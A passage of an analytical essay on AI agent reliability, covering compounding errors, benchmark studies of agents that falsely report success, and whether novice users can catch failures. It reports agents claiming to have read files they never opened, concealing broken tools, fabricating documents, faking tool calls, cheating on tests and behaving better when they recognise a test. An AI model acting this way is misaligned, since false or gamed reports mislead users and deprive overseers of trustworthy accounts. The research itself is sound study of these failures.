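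The models tested were less likely to get the early steps of a task right when more steps followed. In the first experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Three further experiments found the same pattern. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

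Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and only a small part from the request for more answers. On the second model, the lists accounted for about half. More material in the prompt therefore made the models worse at steps they could otherwise do, so earlier errors were not the only cause of the extra errors.

Performance also got worse during a run. If the models had been as reliable in the second half of the 48-step task as in the first, their chance of completing the whole task would have been the square of their chance of completing the first half. In the first experiment, their success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that. These were small models doing an artificial exercise, and larger ones may cope better with long lists. But sⁿ can overestimate success on long tasks if s was measured on short ones.

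### When one error leads to another

One mistake can lead to more, as with the potter's misread price list. In the simple model, these later mistakes don't lower the chance of success below sⁿ, because the first mistake has already ruined the job. They matter when somebody could still have repaired the first one, because they make the repair larger.

When errors come in clusters, sⁿ can underestimate how often an agent completes a task. For example, an agent might misunderstand one job in ten and get half the steps in that job wrong, but make no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy is 95% per step, as in the 50-step example, yet it completes 90% of jobs instead of 7.7%. Success on long tasks therefore depends on whether errors are scattered across every job or concentrated in a few, as well as on average accuracy.

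Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that real agents do worse than the simple formula predicts because errors lead to more errors. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task and two set-ups, for 23,392 runs. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. In the standard set-up, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% on the next group and about 51% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. It was 52% on the longest tasks.

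Success rates clearly decline on longer tasks, but the paper's argument that they fall faster than expected rests on selected models. For Qwen3 30B, the paper raises the 75.8% success rate on short tasks to the fourth power to predict 33% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The actual rate was 22%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for instance, had a predicted success rate of about 30% and an actual rate of 63%.

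Khanal and colleagues also found that long tasks often went wrong at the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part of the task in 1% of its short runs, but in 25% of its longest ones. The researchers took this as a sign that errors were leading to more errors. The result fits at least as well with Zhao's finding that a longer task makes the early steps harder, or with the possibility that the longest tasks simply began with harder steps.

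Some runs did collapse in a way that looks like one error leading to another. Khanal and colleagues call it a "meltdown" when an agent stops making coherent progress and begins, for example, to repeat actions or invent results. They detected meltdowns by checking whether the agent's choice of tools suddenly became erratic, and found them in up to 19% of runs for the strongest models, which tended to attempt more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory for notes to themselves did not help any of the ten models on long tasks, and made some perform worse.

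### Recovery and the steps that matter

A task can still succeed after a wrong step if the agent notices and corrects it. An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of them has an effective error rate of 1%, which raises its success rate on the 50-step job from 7.7% to about 61%.

Most of the agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents measurements by Rabanser and colleagues, cope well with technical faults, with 12 of 15 scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. But a tool that fails usually returns an error message that the agent can react to, and the potter's agent got no such message when it misread the prices. Recovery from visible faults is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recover from its own misunderstandings.

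The same agents were more sensitive to the wording of their instructions, scoring between 0.76 and 0.96 when the Princeton researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. Novices could be at a disadvantage from the start if they word their requests less conventionally than experts do, although the researchers did not compare users.

Many steps also matter very little. The potter's agent might choose a slightly different shade of blue and do her no harm. If only ten of the 50 steps can ruin a job, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of cases. But a single wrong step can do most of the damage. In the Princeton tests, the most common violations of safety rules were incorrect charges and refunds. An agent can hold a polite and sensible conversation with a customer and still send the wrong amount of money or send it to the wrong place.

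### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat a success on the same task. Khanal and colleagues cite an older customer-service test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed only 25% of tasks correctly eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very poor at others, much as GPT-5 was in METR's tests.

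The Princeton group ran 15 agents repeatedly on two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for open-ended questions that may require browsing the web. The newest models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%, but the overall reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87. On the open-ended questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

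This is the main evidence for the claim that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, and part of the contrast comes from how the group defines reliability. The overall score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Even weak agents scored highly for robustness, which left little room for improvement. The measure of whether an agent gets consistent outcomes is

(2a − 1)²,

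where a is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 on this measure, ahead of an agent with 71.1% accuracy that scored 0.71. A company may value predictable failure because it can plan around it, but a novice who needs a working result gains nothing from an agent that fails every time.

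The researchers also tested whether agents were more confident on tasks they completed than on tasks they failed. A score of 1 means that confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and none of the 15 scored above 0.75. A novice who relied on an agent's confidence to decide which results to trust would often choose badly.

Two corrections to the study show how hard such measurements are. The original consistency formula gave a task a score of zero unless every attempt had the same result, a mistake that other researchers pointed out. The group also discovered that agents could sometimes find the answers to the open-ended questions, for example on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Both problems have been fixed, and the main finding still holds.

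### Longer and messier work

Models released since then are more capable, but they still fall short on some ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

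Newsroom America reports that in METR's recent tests, models continued to improve quickly where a computer can check the result, but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. METR had earlier found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically.

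Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times those Google reports. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because METR had not measured those models, so the METR figures are extrapolations from another index, and the companies may define a task differently. Still, a horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks plausibly overstates what an agent can do in a working company, where much of the job depends on unwritten knowledge.

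Some crimes may resemble METR's tasks more than others. Breaking into a system with a known flaw may be close to them, because it has a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. A fraud that depends on winning someone's confidence over several weeks is less like them. The number of hours a job would take a person is therefore a poor measure of the risk unless one also knows what kind of job it is.

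### When compounding separates novices from experts

Errors compound in the same way for experts and novices if their instructions are equally good and nobody intervenes. Under those conditions, an agent with a 7.7% chance of completing a job has that chance whoever assigns it. The difference between experts and novices comes from what they do about the errors.

In the earlier example, the programmer recognises 80% of failures and the potter 10%, and the agent can fix three in four of those they point out. On the 50-step job, with 95% accuracy per step, the programmer gets a working result about 63% of the time and the potter about 15%. If accuracy per step rises to 99.8%, the figures become 96% and 91%. The gap between them shrinks from 48 percentage points to 5 because there are fewer failures to notice.

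An expert can also stop errors from compounding. Suppose the programmer checks the work after every ten steps, recognises any error and has the agent redo that part. Each part comes out right about 60% of the time, so the whole job takes roughly 84 steps on average. An operator who can judge only the finished product has to start again from the beginning after each failure, so the same agent will need about 13 complete attempts, or 650 steps, which is almost eight times as much work.

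The potter could also work in stages if mistakes were obvious when they happened. If the misread price list had crashed the site, she could have stopped the agent and told it to try again before it built the checkout. But the site didn't crash, so the agent went on to build the checkout.

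## How often agents report success when they have failed

Once the potter's agent has built a checkout using the wrong prices, its final report is her best chance of finding out. In tests, agents' reports often omit errors and skipped work, but the rate depends heavily on the task, the model and what the researchers count as a false report.

### Mistakes, false reports and lies

A false report of success can be an honest mistake. A researcher can identify a false report by comparing it with the actual state of the world, such as the orders in a shop's database, without knowing how the agent worked.

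Comparing an agent's report with the record of its steps reveals overclaiming. The potter's agent overclaimed because its report of the checkout test didn't match that record, and this would be true even if the checkout worked. An agent that accurately reports passing a badly designed test has not overclaimed, even if the first customer then can't pay.

Evidence that a failure was silent has to include what the operator could see. If a backup stops working but the operator gets an email about it, the failure was not silent.

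Deliberate deception is much harder to prove than a false report, which an agent might produce through carelessness or habit. To prove deception, a researcher needs evidence that the agent had registered the truth and that misleading someone served its aims. Tampering with the evidence is a stronger sign of deception than a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which carelessness explains poorly. Measuring overclaiming relies on truthful records, so such tampering could also distort the results.

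### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming on long but feasible tasks. It has five review jobs: auditing security, checking a company's server configuration, deciding whether payment software is ready for release, reviewing mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks. In each job, the agent must review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. Each proprietary model can take in all the files for a job at once, so those agents had room to read everything.

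The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. In the planning job, one defect is a nightly backup that reports success although its remote copy has been failing for weeks. This is very close to the potter's problem.

They tested 12 models, running eight proprietary ones in their makers' command-line products and four open-weight ones in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain what their review had covered. A program worked out which files each agent had opened. The standard was generous, since a single line found only in one file was enough to count that file as opened.

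In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8% of them, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. It admitted that the review was incomplete in the other 19.6%. About 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report.

Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Grok-4.6 opened 106 of the 519 planning files, claimed to have read every one, and missed the broken backup.

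Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software. This was true, but an agent can compile code without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules. A programmer might notice that the report said "compiled" rather than "read", but the potter probably would not.

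| Model | Opened every file | Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | Explicit false claims, among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 55% |
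| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 56% |

The ranking depends on what counts as dishonest. Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled users in about the same share of their incomplete reviews, but Fable 5 nearly always did so with a false claim, while Grok-4.6 did so mostly by omission. A test that counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the 12 models.

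Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable Claude and GPT models were more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones. Making agents share the reading with helper agents led to more complete reviews, but not to more honest reports on the incomplete ones.

The false claims often hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. The main reason seems to be that agents rarely reported a defect unless they had read all the evidence for it. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had and only 1.8% when they hadn't. But the 1.8-fold difference pools easy and hard jobs and stronger and weaker models, so some of it may reflect which reviews agents cut short. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but they had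 warned their users.

In nearly a fifth of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Agents also sometimes read a defect and still missed it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof. An agent that does this may be describing the proof it expects, and counting the files it opened would not detect that mistake.

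### How far to trust the 80%

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the report on each incomplete review as an admission, an omission or a false claim. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every case eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong, since a biased judge would repeat the same error. Most of the split verdicts were between omission and false claim, which does not affect the 80.4% figure.

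Someone planning a team's work can sensibly search the files for urgent items and skip the rest, so an unread file is not always a failure. OverclaimBench counts this as misleading if the report doesn't mention the unread files. The explicit false claims are harder to excuse, because the agent could have described its shortcut. Claude Opus 5 did this in one run, listing the groups of files it had only searched and what it had searched them for.

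The researchers also made the jobs demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and may be much too high for a short task. The researchers refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models. Smyth and colleagues also cite some evidence from ordinary work. In an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent's behaviour departed from what the user wanted.

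### Refunds that never happened

OverclaimBench measures whether agents did the work they reported, while *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured whether the reported result existed. In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that a reservation had been changed and that a $686 refund was on its way, but the database contained no record of this.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's closing message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and checked 200 by hand. The hand labels agreed with the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

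False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline setting and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. In telecoms, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. In the other two settings, only the agent could change anything, and the customer had to rely on the agent's report.

This fits the idea that a visible outcome protects people who lack expertise. If an agent says the phone works and the customer can see that it doesn't, the conversation continues. But Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one setting let the customer see the outcome, and that setting also differed from the others in other ways. For example, phone troubleshooting may lend itself to handing the customer over to a human, which counted as an honest failure.

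The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between airline and retail. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model designed to reason at length before it answers. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. AI judges that read the same conversations were poor at spotting false successes.

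Advani found an even higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Agents recorded a verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of those they recorded success. These labels are cleaner than those from tau2-bench because they don't depend on the wording of a message. But the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The figure also leaves out 3,120 runs with no verdict, and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

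On AppWorld's easiest tasks, agents claimed success in 88% of these failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. Operators may therefore be wrong to trust an agent's report more because the task was easy, although agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks.

### When the task is impossible

Guo and colleagues tested what agents do when they cannot succeed. They gave 11 models 200 tasks and sabotaged each one, for example by breaking the tool that reads files or by asking for a document that does not exist. They counted an agent as honest if it reported the problem, or if it made up an answer but disclosed that it had done so.

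When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents concealed the failure in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but didn't contain the answer, the average rose to 76%. If the folder also held a readable file with a similar name, in 54% of tasks the agents answered from that file without mentioning the switch. When the requested document did not exist, in 45% of tasks they wrote a fake one and gave no hint that it was fake.

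Every task was impossible as set, so these figures measure how agents respond to failure, not how often they fail. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models under test. But the failures were ordinary, and in most of them the agent had received an error message or could see that the information was missing. The agent could therefore have reported these problems, unlike the potter's misread price list.

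The wording of the request made a large difference to how often models concealed problems. Some tasks required an answer in a strict format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Separately, they told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual. Concealment fell from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. A novice can add that instruction as easily as an expert can, although a good deal of concealment remains.

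### Why agents overclaim

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same score. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this has taught models to seek "apparent success". He mainly blames the grading of tasks that are hard to check.

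A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a report of success earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and nothing if the grader catches it out, while an honest admission of failure earns a points. If the grader catches a share c of false reports, a false report earns 1 − c on average. Training then favours honesty only if

a > 1 − c.

A grader that catches 70% of false reports would have to give more than 0.3 points for admitting failure for admissions to score higher on average than bluffs. If it gives nothing for an admitted failure, bluffing scores higher on average even when the grader catches 95% of bluffs. But rewarding admissions too generously could teach agents to give up early, particularly if the training also penalises long runs.

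Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, then training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on jobs where the work is tedious and easy to claim falsely. Better graders would help with the problem Greenblatt describes, but here the company would also need training tasks long enough that the model sometimes skips something.

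Guo and colleagues add that a failed tool often produces only a short line of text, with no instruction about what to do next. The agent may treat the failure as a minor glitch and carry on.

None of these studies tests its explanation by changing how a model is trained. The most direct support comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. This training seems to have helped only in some situations. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document did not exist, but it concealed that it had no download tool in 72.5% of tasks. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

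Greenblatt doubts that the models are deliberately lying. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 typically replied at once that it had not. The information was evidently available to the model, and an agent trying to deceive its user would be unlikely to disclose it so readily. Greenblatt suspects the cause is a mix of learned habits and self-serving reasoning. This account is based on one researcher's experience with two models, on work that was unusually hard to check.

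In Greenblatt's experience, the parts that agents skipped were mostly difficult ones where nobody would immediately see whether the work had been done. One agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Greenblatt discovered the problem by trying to use the machines. If this pattern is general, agents will skip work on the potter's backups before they skip work on her home page.

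### Is honesty improving?

AI agents have become much more honest on some measures. The rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic also measures false claims of completion specifically in its recent system cards.

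Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs, or 39% of all its runs. Both results could be accurate, because a model may summarise code honestly and still exaggerate how many of 240 proofs it read. The June system card also covers 886 sessions of real work inside Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the recurring problems in those sessions included skipping checks that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

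Later releases do not show steady progress in honesty. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to by a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. This is a different fault from overclaiming. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the same system card, places Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5 but slightly below Opus 5 on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour.

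In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated about 10% of the time in tests that offer agents a tempting shortcut, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. Its descriptions of its work were so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they show that a false report can mislead an experienced tester who has the code.

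Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When peralice added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour. Until somebody estimates it, a low rate of false claims in a system card is weak evidence about what happens in the potter's shop. Smyth and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using neutral, realistic prompts, but if models are more honest when they suspect a test, OverclaimBench understates the true rate.

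Anthropic's guide for users of the model, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section for cases where "a turn ends before the work is done", so Anthropic evidently still expects some trouble. In April, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Those estimates were for the kind of work Greenblatt was doing, scaled up as models improve. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree.

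### What a success report is worth

How much should a novice believe a report of success? The answer depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how honest it is. With p again the agent's chance of success, let f be the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports all of its real successes, a success report is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

On the 50-step job, the agent succeeded 7.7% of the time. If it reports 80% of its failures as successes, a success report is right only about 9% of the time, so the report has told the potter almost nothing. If the agent reports just 5% of its failures as successes, the report is right about 63% of the time. The same calculation works for better agents:

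| True success rate | Success report is right if 80% of failures are reported as successes | Success report is right if 5% of failures are reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 9% | 63% |
| 61% | 66% | 97% |
| 90% | 92% | over 99% |

The shares of 80% and 5% are illustrative. The 80% happens to be close to OverclaimBench's headline figure, but that figure is the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports, and an incomplete review can still be a good one. Advani's figures are closer to what the formula needs. In the airline tests, agents succeeded 78% of the time and claimed success in 45% of their failures. If they also claimed success whenever they succeeded, a success report would raise the chance that the agent had succeeded from 78% to about 89%, and about one success report in nine would still be false.

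The table also shows that success reports can become more trustworthy without agents becoming more honest. If an agent rarely fails, 92% of its success reports can be true even though it reports success after about 80% of its failures. Each false report may then do more damage, because the operator has less reason to doubt it.

Retrying does little to help a novice whose agent is dishonest. Suppose the potter restarts the 50-step job each time the agent admits failure, and stops when it reports success. If attempts are independent, the agent that falsely reports success on about 80% of its failures will report success after one or two attempts, but she will have a working shop only 9% of the time. With the more honest agent, she will need about eight attempts and will have a working shop 63% of the time.

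An agent's honesty could even make up for its user's lack of expertise. If the potter recognises a failure only when the agent admits it, then d, the share of failures she recognises, is 1 − f. If the agent again fixes three in four of the failures she points out, she gets a working result on the 50-step job about 22% of the time with the agent that reports success on about 80% of its failures, and about 73% of the time with the one that does so on about 5%. The second figure is higher than the 63% for the programmer, who recognised 80% of failures unaided.

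But an agent can admit only the failures it has detected. The potter's agent had nothing in its record to show that the prices were wrong, so even an honest report would have omitted the mistake.

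## Whether a novice can tell that the work has failed

If the agent's report does not mention the wrong prices, the potter can still discover them by inspecting the work, including the record of the agent's steps, or by using the shop and watching what happens. Both could raise d, the share of failures she recognises. In experiments, people who inspect an agent's work miss many errors, even when they have some relevant skill. Watching the outcome can work as well for a novice as for an expert, but only on some tasks.

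### Reading the agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents, so novices would probably have done worse. The agent's record listed every action, with summaries and screenshots.

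In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands at once. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, a line in the record showed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

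The second study gave participants a shorter summary in place of the long record, which was still available. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is tentative. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The potter could do the same, since reading the price list, adding tax and building a checkout is a reasonable plan.

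The third study compared the ordinary record with a new interface that linked a checklist to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the record and four with the interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
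| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made people faster and more confident, but it did not help them catch more errors. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new one. The study was small, and nobody worked without a record, so it can't show whether a record is better than none. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which a novice often could not do.

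Some first-time users don't notice that the agent has stopped working. Shome and colleagues found that 14 of their 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. One of the two agents generally froze without an error message, and many of its users did not notice until the interviewer stepped in. Others blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. The agents' records were little help to people who didn't understand them; one participant could not tell whether entries such as "clicking element" meant something was wrong.

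Ordinary knowledge sometimes helped. One participant became suspicious when an agent found a rental car for $10 a day. The potter similarly knows what her own mugs cost, so if she put one through the checkout, she might notice that the total was too high.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention, and experts lose skills they no longer practise. People who rely on agents while learning a task may never acquire the skills. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how fast this happens with agents. If they are right, the gap between how well experts and novices can check an agent's work could shrink because experts get worse, and months of using an agent might not turn a novice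 into a competent supervisor.

### Novices and experts looking for errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison for code. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the tests failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the tests missed.

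Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and even the beginners could write simple scripts. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, whereas people who knew a lot about AI did well in the cybersecurity competition.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required tests, but their extra checks were often generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

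Some useful checks required no programming. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. The potter could do that if she thought of it. People may learn to think of such checks. After participants saw their first-round results, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although some of the gain may have come from practice.

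In the closest comparison for data analysis, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The researchers classed eight as experts in data science and twelve as novices. Participants could read in the task description that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a label for who had left from some of the variables, then used the same variables to predict it. Such a model can score above 90% for accuracy without learning anything about who leaves.

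Six experts and nine novices got as far as building a model. Four of the experts' models and seven of the novices' had this flaw, and none of those 11 people noticed it. Experts understood their own analyses better, averaging 51% on questions about them, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent.

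Neither study measures how often experts and complete novices recognise the same failures, so neither can be used to estimate the checking gap. Everyone in the programming study could program, and each participant in the data study produced a different analysis.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people with no professional experience of programming or data science, but had no expert group for comparison. Ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed eight AI analyses described in plain language. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three best reviewers. Participants found no flaw consistently, and each of them missed some serious flaws. Technical ignorance was only part of the problem, because most participants did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, which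 anyone in marketing should know about.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu set out the AI's steps more clearly. Eight of nine reviewers noticed that the AI had tested a single price when the task called for a range, compared with five of ten before. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine reviewers noticed.

Novices seem to have trouble checking AI's work even when they know it can be wrong. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and be wrong. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never checked were non-developers. These are self-reports,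 but people who did more coding without AI reported checking more often, which fits the idea that the ability to check comes from doing the work.

Experts can also make the result worse by rejecting good work. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct advice from an AI. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. The formula for the operator's chance of success doesn't account for wrongly rejected work. This omission matters more as agents improve, because a larger share of the work that experts question will have been right.

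### Watching the outcome

People can often recognise a result they could not produce. Someone who cannot repair a boiler can tell when the radiators are warm, and the potter can tell when a customer's payment reaches her bank account. The payment tests hundreds of the agent's steps at once, without her needing to know which could have gone wrong. She can judge failures that show up this way as well as the programmer can, so most of the checking gap disappears.

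But even when the outcome is visible, the operator can notice failures only in the parts she happens to look at. In *FlowCheck* (2026), three AI systems each built four small web applications, including a shop with promotional codes. The researchers listed beforehand what each application should do, then checked by hand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application. A novice could write a similar list, but might leave out anything she did not know a shop needed, such as backups.

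Operators who notice a failure do not necessarily know how to fix it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into an AI tool, hoping it would fix them. Newer tools may need less help. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer had a nearly bug-free application after four rounds of testing and correction. The non-developer did about 80% of the work, but the result may have depended on the developer's 20%.

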